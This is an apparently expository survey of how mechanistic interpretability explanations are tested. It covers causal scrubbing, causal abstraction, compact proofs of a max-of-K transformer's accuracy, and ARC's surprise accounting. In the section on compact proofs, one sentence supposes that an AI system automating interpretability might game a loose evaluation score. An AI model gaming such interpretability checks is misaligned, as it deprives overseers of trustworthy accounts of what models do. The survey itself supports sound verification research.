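The scores fell as the claims became more specific. Adding the claim that the count heads rely on the first-layer head's output at the first bracket lowered performance to 88 per cent. As a control, the researchers replaced that output with the one from a completely random string and still recovered 84 per cent. The specific claim about what the first-layer head supplies therefore accounted for only four percentage points.

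The depth head was harder to explain. Its input at each position could now come from a different string, and a false alarm at any one of up to 40 positions was enough to turn the answer to "unbalanced". The score rose from 77 to 84 per cent once the researchers accounted for the fact that the first-layer head also attends slightly to brackets on its left. In the combined hypothesis, which mixed activations from up to 51 strings, the errors were roughly additive. The researchers suspect that part of the shortfall comes from a path they had assumed was irrelevant, in which the remaining second-layer head seems to detect some depth failures and pass them on to a count head.

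It is hard to say how good 72 per cent is. A program that ignored the string and always gave a 26 per cent chance of balance would score 87 per cent on the same scale, with a loss of about 0.57, less than half that of the scrubbed network. Its score is so high because the baseline uses shuffled outputs, which are confident and often wrong, so the baseline's loss is very high. The researchers later acknowledged that they should have included the comparison with a constant guess. They replied that the scrubbed network is also overconfident, and that adjusting its confidence would probably lower its loss a good deal. The scrubbed network is still more accurate, at 82 per cent, than a program that always answers "unbalanced", at 74 per cent.

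Redwood Research found something similar with induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts B when A appears again. The usual account of how attention heads do this recovered only 35 per cent of performance in a two-layer model without feed-forward parts. When the team let information flow along additional paths, the figure rose to 86 per cent. The test helped them find a better but more complicated explanation.

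A few months after publication, one author wrote that they no longer knew what the percentages meant, and suggested judging explanations by what people could do with them, such as constructing inputs that fool the network. The poor scores contributed to the team's decision to give up interpretability research. But a researcher who applied causal scrubbing to the modular addition model reported that its explanation held up quite well.

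### Errors that cancel

The test can also be too lenient. The post *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* describes trials on artificial programs whose workings were known in advance. One program added four digits from left to right, and each of 24 hypotheses claimed a different order. The scores were sensible. Swapping the first two digits in a hypothesis made no difference, because the program starts by adding those two together, and orders further from the truth had higher losses. But the post also reports false hypotheses that recovered 100 per cent of performance.

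One of these concerns a program that should add up a list of numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1. The program adds them correctly, then adds 2 by mistake, so its error is always 2. The false hypothesis is that the last number is irrelevant, so the test can replace it at random. Half the time the replacement is the same number and the error stays at 2. A quarter of the time −1 replaces 1 and the error is 0, and in the remaining quarter 1 replaces −1 and the error is 4. The average error is still 2, so the hypothesis passes.

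In another example, a program should output 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1 (the XOR function), but it returns the first bit, so it is right half the time. If the hypothesis is that it returns the second bit, the test can randomise the first. The program is still right half the time, so the false hypothesis passes. This sort of cancellation is more likely when the program performs badly, because replacements then have more room to improve the output on some inputs.

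Something similar happened with the bracket checker, although it was nearly perfect. When the researchers split the depth head's input at each position into several terms and took each term from a different string, the score rose from 77 to as much as 84 per cent. This hypothesis was more specific, so it should have been harder to satisfy. The score rose because the independent samples diluted the stray signals that caused false alarms. The researchers did not count the improvement as genuine, because the same hypothesis also allows all the terms to come from one string, which brings the score back to 77 per cent.

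Comparing losses input by input is an obvious remedy. In the addition example, the loss changes by 2 on half the inputs, so the average absolute change is 1 and the false hypothesis fails. The test could also let an adversary pick the most damaging replacements that the hypothesis allows. But comparing outputs more closely penalises an explanation for leaving out random interference, even if the explanation is right about why the network performs well. This is a reasonable objection when the aim is to explain performance, but a full account of a layer has to include the interference.

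The test also accepts an explanation that is right about a component's result but vague about its method. For positive numbers, "x is greater than y" and "1/x is less than 1/y" always have the same answer. If the explanation has a single node for the whole comparison, the test can't distinguish the two. To test the method, the researcher must give each intermediate step its own node.

### Counting the explanations that pass

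Causal scrubbing makes only replacements that should leave the answer unchanged. Causal abstraction, a closely related framework, also makes replacements that should change it in a predictable way. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents the framework as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability.

A researcher could test the bracket checker this way by running it on `(())` and pasting in the result of the depth test from `())(`. The algorithm then outputs "unbalanced", and the network should too. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. A score of 100 per cent seems to be strong evidence that the network runs the algorithm, unless other algorithms also score 100 per cent.

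In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such rival explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network that computes XOR and has two hidden layers of three neurons each. They searched it in two ways, matching the two orders in which researchers in the field usually work.

One search began with circuits, which are subsets of the network's neurons and connections. The researchers ran every possible circuit by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose output is consistent with the neuron's activations. They found 535.8 valid interpretations per circuit on average, or about 45,500 in all.

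The other search began with an algorithm and looked for neurons that could hold its intermediate results with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. The researchers tried only two algorithms on this network, and both fitted, in a total of 159 different ways.

Some of these explanations are similar to each other. In a second XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit. In half of them, a certain neuron is a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only if both inputs are 1. In the other half, it is a NOR gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 0. The threshold between low and high activation is −0.003 in the NAND readings and 0.321 in the NOR readings. The neuron's activation evidently lies between these values when exactly one input is 1, and a reading with only two levels has to group that case with one of the others. A description with three levels could keep it separate.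 In the same network, two of the four algorithms that passed use the same neurons and differ only in which value is called 1.

Other rivals differ more, because they use different neurons or an extra intermediate step. The number of explanations also grows quickly with the size of the hidden layers. As these went from two neurons to five, the median number per network rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. The circuit figures are underestimates, since the researchers had to skip the larger circuits. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because it leaves the network less spare capacity.

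The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could not search all of it, but they found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers, which had three neurons each. These results don't establish how many rivals an explanation of a transformer layer would have, but they do put the burden of proof on anyone who assumes there is only one explanation.

Two explanations of a network that agree on every tested input may disagree on others, so a researcher who wants to predict a layer's behaviour on arbitrary inputs needs to know which one is right. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* points out that an explanation offers no more reassurance than the worst mechanism compatible with it. One argument that the choice doesn't matter is that physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different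 quantities but make the same predictions. That comparison fails if the two explanations of the network disagree on untested inputs.

A better response is to demand more of each explanation. Méloux and colleagues note that causal abstraction in its original form requires the algorithm to account for every state of the network, and that any omission needs a causal justification. Many of the XOR rivals exist only because the tests let them ignore neurons or intermediate activation levels. Requiring completeness would therefore reduce the number of rivals, though it can seem pedantic when the goal is to find the main algorithm.

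### Any algorithm, any network

Completeness is not enough if the researcher has too much freedom in matching the algorithm to the network. A variable in the algorithm need not correspond to a particular set of neurons, so researchers use an alignment map. This is a reversible function φ that turns a layer's activations h into a new list of numbers, φ(h), of the same length. Researchers assign some of these numbers to each variable in the algorithm. To swap a variable, they apply φ to the activations from two inputs, exchange the numbers for that variable, and use the inverse of φ to turn the result back into activations.

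The usual map is an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the space of activations. Researchers train it so that the network's answers after a swap match the algorithm's. The definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear, however. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the map's complexity, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task. The proof covers swaps between values that actual inputs produce, which are the ones researchers use in practice. It needs five assumptions:

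- The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do.
- At every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activations that lead to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

Most of these assumptions are mild. Sutter and colleagues show that the second is almost certain to hold for a transformer with random weights, if rounding is ignored. The third can fail in theory, but language models with large vocabularies seem able to produce all their possible outputs.

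The assumptions suggest how such a map can exist. Since no two inputs produce the same activations, a complicated enough function can recover the input from them, calculate the algorithm's variable, and write it into the numbers assigned to that variable. After a swap, the inverse function can convert the new combination into activations that produce whatever answer the algorithm predicts, because such activations always exist. The map then carries out the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce each answer. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

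A map that exists in theory might be impossible to find by training, so the researchers also ran experiments. They used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and the indirect object identification task. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to supply the name "Juana". The algorithm uses one intermediate variable to record whether the giver is named first or second, then outputs the other name.

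When the map was an eight-layer neural network, the algorithm perfectly matched untrained models of every size on sentences the map had not seen in training. These models had random weights and could not do the task. The match was also close to perfect at every stage of the largest model's training, although that model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. A linear map's accuracy, by contrast, rose roughly in step with the model's own and approached 100 per cent only in the fully trained model.

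A powerful map does not always succeed. On a task about whether pairs of vectors are equal, the researchers tested an algorithm that copies the first vector and then works out the answer. None of their maps scored above about 50 per cent, probably because even the non-linear one was too small. For another algorithm on the same task, the most complex map scored above 80 per cent on an untrained network. What the score measures depends heavily on the map, and a high score with a flexible map is weak evidence about the network.

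The natural reply is to require the map to be linear. A linear map can't carry out the algorithm itself, and the results on untrained models suggest that a linear match is informative. The modular addition account already meets this requirement, since its sines and cosines lie along fixed directions in the activations. But a linear map may miss information that a network uses, and there is good evidence that some networks encode certain properties non-linearly. In the trained networks for the vector task, linear maps worked much less well at the third layer than at earlier layers, while non-linear maps worked at all of them. Either the third layer holds the variables in a non-linear form, or the non-linear maps computed the variables themselves. The scores fit both possibilities, which is why Sutter and colleagues call the situation a dilemma.

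Causal scrubbing avoids trained maps because it replaces a component's whole activation. But it has a similar loophole, since the researcher may rewrite the network in any equivalent form before the test. For example, they can split a feed-forward part's output into f(x) and the remainder, FFN(x) − f(x), and declare the remainder irrelevant. Because f can be anything, a restriction on maps would have to cover the choice of f as well.

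### Choosing among the survivors

One way to limit the map without banning non-linear ones is to count its length as part of the explanation. The idea comes from an older debate about probes, small models that researchers train to read a property off a network's activations. A powerful enough probe can learn the property by itself, and one proposed remedy was to measure how many bits it needs to do so. Applied to causal abstraction, two-part description length would add up the bits needed to describe the algorithm, describe the map and correct the remaining errors. A map that performed the whole computation itself when applied to an untrained model would then add many bits to the total.

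Many ordinary maps would also account for most of an explanation's length. An orthogonal matrix for a stream of 1,024 numbers has 523,776 free parameters, while the algorithm for the mango sentence has a single yes-or-no variable. Describing only the direction that holds the variable takes fewer numbers, but it still takes 1,024, so the map would still be most of the explanation. The total length also depends on the precision of those numbers and the language used to describe the map, both of which the researcher has to choose.

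Description length would not always decide between explanations either. The NAND and NOR readings of the XOR neuron each need one gate and one threshold, so their descriptions are about equally long. Where lengths do differ, the difference may be too small to justify a choice. Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is reason enough to reject an entirely different explanation, and in their experiments simplicity did not narrow the candidates to one. Sutter and colleagues add that researchers never agreed on how to balance accuracy against complexity for probes.

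The explanatory virtues framework in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Evaluating Explanations* uses a wider range of criteria, drawn from four approaches in the philosophy of science. Under the Bayesian approach, an explanation is better if it predicts the data well and was plausible beforehand. Thomas Kuhn's criteria include scope, consistency with other knowledge and fruitfulness for further research. The third approach is Deutsch's hard-to-vary criterion, and the fourth is the nomological approach, which favours explanations that appeal to general laws.

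These criteria can separate explanations that are equally accurate and equally long. The NAND reading is easy to vary because moving one threshold turns it into a NOR reading that fits just as well, which is a reason to distrust both. An account of modular addition that covers many networks has more scope than one that covers a single network. But the framework has no fixed rule for weighing one virtue against another. A researcher must still decide whether an explanation with wide scope is better than a more accurate one that applies to a single layer, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi list a clear definition of simplicity among the open problems. Of the existing methods, they consider compact proofs especially promising because these account for several virtues at once. A shorter proof reflects a simpler explanation, and a tighter guarantee on the network's accuracy reflects a more faithful one.

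## Finding the largest number: explanations turned into proofs

Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions both check an explanation on a sample of swaps, and false explanations can pass. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues instead require a researcher to use the explanation to prove something about the network over all its inputs, with less computation than trying them all would take.

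### A layer that picks the largest number

The model reads K numbers and should output the largest. In the main experiments K is 4 and the numbers run from 0 to 63, so there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. The model is a transformer with one layer and one attention head, and no feed-forward part, normalisation or biases. Its residual stream has 32 dimensions. The head has 4,096 weights, and the embeddings and output matrix bring the total to 8,320. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random seeds, which were right on 99.92 per cent of inputs on average.

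With so few parts, the researchers could multiply the matrices together and read the results as tables. The model answers at the last position, and the 64-by-64 query-key table gives the attention score from each possible number there to each possible number in the sequence. The researchers split this table by singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each a column times a row, in order of strength. The first pattern was about 620 times stronger than the second. Its column is nearly constant, so the last number hardly affects the scores. Its row rises by an average of 1.236 each time the number being scored increases by 1. After the softmax, each number therefore gets about e^1.236 ≈ 3.44 times the weight of the number one smaller.

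The output-value table shows what each number adds to the 64 possible answers when the head attends to it. A number raises its own answer by about 21.7 more than it raises the average other answer, so the head copies whatever it attends to. Copying fails for numbers below about 7, but only about 0.01 per cent of sequences consist entirely of such small numbers.

Given 5, 17, 9 and 16, the head puts about 77 per cent of its attention on 17 and 23 per cent on 16. If each number raised all the other answers equally, 17 would beat 16 by (0.775 − 0.225) × 21.7 ≈ 11.9. On the hardest inputs, such as 16, 17, 16 and 16, 17 gets 53 per cent of the attention and the three 16s together get 47 per cent, so the lead shrinks to about 1.5.

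Two further parts seem to matter little on average. Zeroing the position-dependent part of the attention scores changed the average accuracy from 99.92 to 99.93 per cent. The direct path, which carries the last number to the output without passing through the head, contributes entries of about 2.5, small next to 21.7. But 2.5 is larger than the lead of 1.5 on the hardest inputs, so the direct path could decide the answer there, and a proof has to cover those inputs too.

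### From an explanation to a guarantee

Each proof consists of a program, the verifier, that takes the model's weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The explanation determines which shortcuts the program uses. If the explanation is wrong, the program returns a low number, but that number is still a valid lower bound on the model's accuracy.

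Gross and colleagues score a proof by its length and its tightness. They measure length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs, since the accompanying argument is short by comparison. Length excludes the time someone spends studying the network to find the proof, so a "compact" proof is one that is quick to check. Tightness is the guaranteed accuracy divided by the true accuracy.

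Proving that accuracy is at least 0 per cent needs no computation, while brute force gives the exact accuracy by running the model on every input. Jason Gross points out in episode 40 of the podcast AXRP (2025) that one can prove any bound between these without understanding the model, by running it on only some of the inputs. For example, running the model on half the inputs and finding it right on all of them proves an accuracy of at least 50 per cent. An explanation therefore earns credit only if it leads to a better bound than this method would with the same amount of computation.

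Testing a few thousand random inputs would give a good estimate of the accuracy with much less computation. Gross wants a proof anyway because random tests can miss rare failures, and because a system built to automate interpretability could not game a proof the way it might game a less rigorous score.

The researchers describe the method as a pessimal ablation, in which the unexplained parts take whatever values would do the most damage. This rules out the cancelling errors that let false hypotheses pass causal scrubbing. But the standard is lenient in another way, because a guarantee about accuracy doesn't cover how confident the model is or which wrong answer it ranks second, although the layer computes both. The method works with any formally specified score, but these experiments used accuracy.

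### What partial understanding buys

The first step down from brute force requires only knowing that the head gets the right answer by attending to a single number. The proof treats everything else as error.

On the input 3, 12, 40, 25, the model would be wrong if it scored 41 above 40. The lead of 41 over 40 is a weighted average with one term for each position. Multiplying it by the softmax's denominator, which is always positive, gives a plain sum with the same sign. Leaving aside the small effects of position, the sum for 3, 12, 40, 25 is exactly halfway between the sums for 3, 3, 40, 25 and 12, 12, 40, 25. If 41 loses on both of these, it must also lose on 3, 12, 40, 25. The program therefore has to check only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. To allow for position, it assumes the worst order.

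The number of cases now grows roughly with 64³, hence the name "cubic proof", whereas brute force has 64^K cases. The difference is modest when K is 4, but Gross estimates that when K is 20, brute force would take about as much computation as training GPT-4.

Shorter proofs cannot check every triple, so they use the rest of the explanation. For example, they group all numbers well below the largest and assume the most harmful of them, which is safe because the head gives these numbers so little attention. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the 151 models.

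| Proof | What it relies on | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Nothing | 0 | 0% | not reported |
| Brute force | Nothing | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | The head attends mainly to one number | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | Attention rises with size and barely depends on the last number | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Low-rank query-key | The query-key table is nearly a single pattern | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
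| Quadratic query-key | The same, with a cheaper bound on the rest of the table | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

By these estimates, the cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force and loses less than five percentage points. (The researchers' complexity formulas, which ignore constant factors, give a reduction closer to 33,000-fold.) Reducing the operations another sixteenfold loses a further 25 points.

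The last column counts the numbers one would still have to look up to describe the model's behaviour fully, if the proof's assumptions about the model's structure hold. Brute force treats each of the 64 answer scores on each of the 64⁴ inputs as a separate fact, for a total of 64⁵ = 2³⁰. The cubic proof needs only the entries of the multiplied-out tables, roughly 12,800. It therefore leaves more numbers unexplained than the model has weights, which is 8,320, or about 2¹³. The low-rank proof leaves about half as many unexplained as the cubic proof.

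These proofs are therefore far shorter than a check of all inputs, but they don't compress the weights much. Gross makes a similar distinction on AXRP, where he says that the method compresses the record of running the network on every input and may not shrink the network itself at all. So a sparse dictionary could lead to a shorter proof even though it adds weights.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies, 100 of them sub-cubic, and tested the method on 604 models with varying K. They found some evidence that the bounds are tighter when the explanation fits the model better. Among proofs that treat the query-key table as a single pattern, the bound was tighter for models in which that pattern was more dominant. The relationship was loose (R² of 0.41), but these proofs all had the same length, so extra computation does not explain the difference.

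### How a remainder loosens the bound

Most of the lost accuracy comes from bounding parts of the calculation separately. Suppose the model's lead is the sum of two terms, f(x, y) and g(y, z), and the program cannot afford to go through every combination of x, y and z. It can find the minimum of each term and add them:

min over x, y, z of [f(x, y) + g(y, z)] ≥ min over x, y of f(x, y) + min over y, z of g(y, z)

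The right-hand side is a valid lower bound, but it can be much too low because the two minima may occur at different values of y. Suppose f is 2 when y is 0 and 9 when y is 1, while g is 8 when y is 0 and 1 when y is 1, plus or minus 0.5 depending on z. The sum is never below 9.5, but adding the separate minima, 2 and 0.5, guarantees only 2.5.

The program can tighten the bound by using the fact that g depends mostly on y. It moves the average of g at each y into the first term, which then equals 10 in both cases. Only the variation of 0.5 remains, and subtracting it gives 9.5, the true minimum. Gross and colleagues call this the mean+diff trick. Without it, the best sub-cubic guarantee in the table falls from 70.2 to 34.9 per cent.

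The variation of 0.5 is an unexplained remainder, and the proof has to assume its worst value. One such worst-case error may be small, but the errors can multiply when several matrices act in sequence. The query-key table is a product of four matrices: an embedding, the query matrix, the key matrix and the embedding again. If the researchers remove the main pattern from each, the remainders look almost random, and their product stays small. To prove that it stays small without multiplying the matrices out, the researchers must assume that the remainders combine in the worst possible way.

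The conference slides for *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* give figures for the largest difference between two entries in the same row of the leftover table, which is the quantity to bound because attention depends only on differences between scores. The true value is about 1.8. Multiplying out part of the product gives a bound of 5.7, while working through the matrices one at a time gives 97, an error allowance so large that the accuracy guarantee becomes worthless.

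The researchers call this "compounding structureless noise" and consider it the main obstacle to shorter proofs. Ordinary ablation would not reveal it. Gross recalls that replacing the query-key table with its main pattern seemed to improve the model, so by the usual test the rest of the table does nothing. In this small model, a researcher can multiply the matrices directly. But when nonlinear functions separate the matrices, as in a deeper network, the researcher has to consider all the ways those functions might respond, and the computation required rises back towards that of brute force.

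The output-value part was hard to compress for a different reason. The head copies 64 possible numbers through a stream of only 32 dimensions, so its table cannot be an exact copying table. The head has to make the diagonal entry the largest in nearly every row while the rows overlap. Gross and colleagues did not understand how the weights achieve this, and could not bound the result with less computation than multiplying out the whole table. Every sub-cubic proof includes that multiplication. They also acknowledge that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insight into the model.

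### Is proof too strict a standard?

ARC, which supported the project, concluded from it that provable guarantees are unworkable as a long-term goal for large networks. Its researchers argue that a proof must account for every way the parts of a network could interact, including interactions that have nothing to do with why the network works. Each of these adds an error term, and the guarantee weakens as the terms accumulate.

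The more general difficulty is that the absence of structure is hard to prove. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although there is no reason to expect anything else. ARC would allow an explanation to assume that no further structure exists until someone points it out. For the largest-number model, an estimate that makes this assumption comes much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs do.

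The objection persuasively explains why the bounds are loose. The gap between 1.8 and 97 reflects how hard it is to reason about random-looking numbers with little computation, and it is not a good reason to think the researchers misunderstood the attention head. But relying on the default assumption gives up part of what made proof attractive. If two components interact harmfully on a few rare inputs, a proof has to allow for it even if nobody has noticed, while an estimate that assumes no interaction will miss it. ARC hopes that a thorough enough search for structure would make such missed interactions unlikely, but it has not yet shown how thorough the search must be.

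The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Gross and colleagues themselves propose replacing worst-case bounds with guarantees about the typical case. On AXRP, Gross describes using proofs for the structured parts of a network and sampling or heuristic estimates for the rest. He also suggests arranging a network's directions in a regular pattern, which could guarantee that they are nearly perpendicular. Random directions in a high-dimensional space almost always are, but confirming this for 10,000 of them means checking about 50 million pairs. He had found no fundamental obstacle to scaling proofs up, at least in theory.

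Another of his proposals is to fine-tune the network until the noise is small enough to bound. Ayonrinde and Jaburi listed a paper on this approach, *Fine-tuning neural networks to match their interpretation* by Jaburi and colleagues, as forthcoming in 2025. Such a proof would hold for the fine-tuned network, so it would explain the original only to the extent that the two still work alike.

### Harder tasks and a larger model

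Apart from the work on the feed-forward part of modular addition networks, the main extension to another task is to finite groups. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied small networks with one hidden layer and no attention. The network receives a pair of permutations of five objects and must output the single permutation that has the same effect as applying one after the other. There are 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 pairs.

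Two earlier teams had examined such networks and published incompatible explanations. Wu and colleagues found structure that both had overlooked, and used it to describe an idealised network with a strong symmetry: the score for an answer depends only on what is left of that answer after undoing the two inputs. The right answer's lead is therefore the same for all 14,400 input pairs. The verifier computes this lead, bounds how far the real network departs from the ideal, and certifies the pairs for which the departure is too small to change the answer.

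The program ran three times faster than brute force and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the trained networks. The researchers could not get a useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations alone. This is a good result for the method because it distinguished between rival explanations that had each seemed well supported, but a threefold speedup is small. For the networks with weaker guarantees, the number alone does not show whether the explanation is wrong or the bound is loose.

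Writing each of these proofs by hand takes a lot of work. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* proposes a way to generate them automatically. A crosscoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses one set of features to reconstruct a network's activations at many layers at once. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) applies it to TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a four-layer language model with about 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. The proof would take the crosscoder's account as its starting point and bound the error layer by layer:

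error after layer l ≤ K_l × (error after layer l − 1) + new error at layer l

Here K_l is the largest factor by which layer l can magnify a difference in its input. The compounding problem also occurs across layers. If every layer could triple a difference and added a new error of 0.1, an initial error of 0.1 could grow to 0.4, 1.3, 4.0 and then 12.1 after four layers.

Much of the new error in a feed-forward part comes from features that act on the same neuron. For each neuron, the proposed proof considers only the strongest feature on the current input and counts the others as error. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplies about 30 per cent of the total feature input to a neuron, measured by absolute size. A training penalty raised that share to 60 per cent with almost no loss of reconstruction quality, and to 92 per cent with a 25 per cent rise in reconstruction error.

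The researchers then deleted everything but the strongest feature at each neuron in the model's second layer. With a moderate penalty, this kept 63 per cent of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10 per cent without the penalty. The full reconstructions recovered over 90 per cent of performance in the first layer but only 13 per cent in the last.

This is the largest model for which anyone in this line of work has set out such a proof, but it is unfinished. The researchers report that their bounds are informative within a single feed-forward part but too loose to guarantee anything about the whole model. They support the narrower claim with the measurements of feature shares and reconstruction error, and do not give a certified accuracy. They have only a partial decomposition of attention, in which few pairs of features interact strongly, and have not yet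 worked out how to handle normalisation. Complete guarantees of accuracy still exist only for small networks trained on a single mathematical task.

One way to certify attention sooner is to prove weaker claims about it. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove statements about attention, such as which positions receive the most weight, that hold for every input within a bounded distance of a given input. Such a certificate is stronger than an observation on one input, but it doesn't apply to inputs outside that distance.

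## Networks of 10 to 432 parameters: understanding measured in bits

ARC asks for a best estimate, rather than the guaranteed minimum that a worst-case proof gives. In ARC's view, explaining a trained network means producing a mechanistic estimate of the network's loss or accuracy, meaning one deduced from the weights. An estimate from sample runs does not qualify, however accurate it is.

Suppose a rough analysis of a network suggests that its average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of the 100 inputs tested, out of 2ⁿ possible inputs. Treating those 100 as a fair sample gives an estimated average of 1. The mechanistic estimate is 100/2ⁿ, which is close to zero for large n, because the analysis gives no reason for the other inputs to behave the same way. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), which contains this example, adds that if the network does output 1 on every input,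 a short explanation should exist. The mechanistic estimate should rise only once someone supplies that explanation.

Mechanistic estimates can be very poor. For a network that chooses among ten answers, 10 per cent is a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy that requires no analysis. ARC therefore grades estimates. By its strictest method, surprise accounting, someone fully understands a network when the total surprise, in bits, is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that selected the network.

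### Surprise in a logic circuit

The total has two terms:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term counts the facts about the network that the explanation relies on and that could easily have been otherwise. The second term measures how unlikely the behaviour still is once those facts are known. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit. The two terms correspond to the length and tightness of a proof, but they can be added because both are measured in bits.

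ARC works through the method on the eight-input logic circuit that always outputs TRUE. Each half has seven AND or OR gates, and some of the wires into them pass through a NOT. A final gate joins the halves.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
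| The NOTs in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Every AND in one half also faces an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

Without an explanation, the output on each of the 256 possible inputs is as unpredictable as a coin toss, so 256 TRUE outputs carry 256 bits of information.

An OR gate outputs TRUE three times out of four if its two inputs are random and independent. Noticing that the final gate is an OR rather than an AND takes one bit. Each TRUE then carries only log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 0.415 bits, which more than halves the total. This already counts as an explanation by ARC's standard, although it is not a proof.

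The pattern of NOTs concerns pairs of wires, one in each half. In the leftmost layer, exactly one wire of every pair passes through a NOT. In later layers, either both do or neither does. There are 15 pairs, so specifying the pattern takes 15 bits. The pattern makes paired wires tend to disagree. Their correlation is −1 in the leftmost layer and roughly halves at each later one, because two gates of different kinds preserve the disagreement and two of the same kind destroy it. At the final gate the correlation is −0.125, so the chance that both inputs are FALSE falls from 0.25 to 0.219, and the chance that the gate outputs TRUE rises to 0.781. This saves 15.08 bits, only 0.08 more than the pattern takes to specify, so the pattern is hardly worth having by itself.

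This observation becomes useful when combined with the last one, that every AND in the top half has an OR opposite it in the bottom half, and vice versa. That takes seven more bits. The bottom half is now exactly the negation of the top half, so the two halves disagree at every step and the final OR always outputs TRUE.

ARC knows that nothing better exists, barring a fluke, because it made the circuit by choosing one half at random and negating it to get the other. The number of choices this fixed is also 23: seven gates and 14 possible NOTs in the second half, the final gate, and the last pair of wires. The total surprise therefore equals the amount of optimisation.

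The same comparison shows whether a lookup table is a good enough explanation. A table of the circuit's outputs takes 256 bits, so it is a bad explanation when a 23-bit one is available. But if a network has memorised 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no facts, a table of them is as good as any explanation could be, because it takes 1,000 bits and training must have applied about 1,000 bits of optimisation to get them all right.

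Surprise accounting resembles two-part description length. A reader of ARC's post asked how they differ, which matters for deciding what a description of a layer should be shorter than. Description length is a way to choose a model for some data. Given 256 inputs that all lead to TRUE, it would pick a trivial circuit that ignores its input. That circuit summarizes the behaviour well but doesn't explain why the original gates produce it. Surprise accounting keeps the original circuit fixed and scores explanations of it.

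A harder objection to answer is that there is no clear reason why noticing an OR gate should take exactly one bit. A reader pointed out that one would also have to specify which gate is meant, and that the number of bits depends on what other kinds of gate were possible. ARC replied that the examples assume a reference class, a population of circuits from which this one might have come, in which each gate is equally likely to be AND or OR and each wire is equally likely to have a NOT or to lack one. ARC conceded that this choice is somewhat arbitrary and that the arbitrariness is an obstacle to formalizing the method. It said that a paper then in preparation would explore the issue without resolving it.

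How much this arbitrary choice matters depends on whether it affects both sides of the comparison. If four kinds of gate had been equally likely, the explanation would have needed two bits for each gate and 31 bits in total. Fixing those gates would also have taken 31 bits of optimisation, so the verdict would not change. This works for a circuit whose maker says how it was made, but nobody has a comparable way to count the bits of optimisation in a trained network, and the two sides could easily end up using different reference classes.

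### An estimate for the largest-number model

The transformer that picks the largest number allows a direct comparison between estimates and proofs. While visiting ARC, Gabriel Wu studied a version that reads ten different numbers from 1 to 64 (*max of k Heuristic Estimator*, 2024). He estimated its soft accuracy, the average probability it gives to the correct answer.

The calculation fixes the value of the largest number, works out the probable activations through the layer, and then averages over every possible value of that number. With the value fixed, the multiplied-out weight tables give the distributions of the attention scores. Wu assumes that the scores are independent at the softmax, and makes the same assumption about the ten positions' contributions when he adds them up for each answer. The assumption can't be exactly right, since attention weights must sum to one, but the calculation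 is an estimate and doesn't have to bound its error.

To keep the computation small, Wu represents each distribution by ten numbers: the averages of its lowest tenth, its next tenth and so on. With two groups instead of ten, one quantity might be represented by 1 and 3, and another by 10 and 20. If the quantities are independent, their sum is equally likely to be 11, 13, 21 or 23. Averaging the lower two and the upper two gives 12 and 22, which represent the sum.

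The estimated accuracy was 0.99992, and the true accuracy, measured on 10,000 random inputs, was 0.99990. Assuming that the model was perfect would have given an error of only 0.0001, so the close match is less impressive than it looks. A better test used 100 copies of the model with random noise added to every weight. The estimates tracked the true accuracy of these copies but were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. Wu was "somewhat satisfied" with this, and noted that the method has few free parameters that he could have tuned to get a good result.

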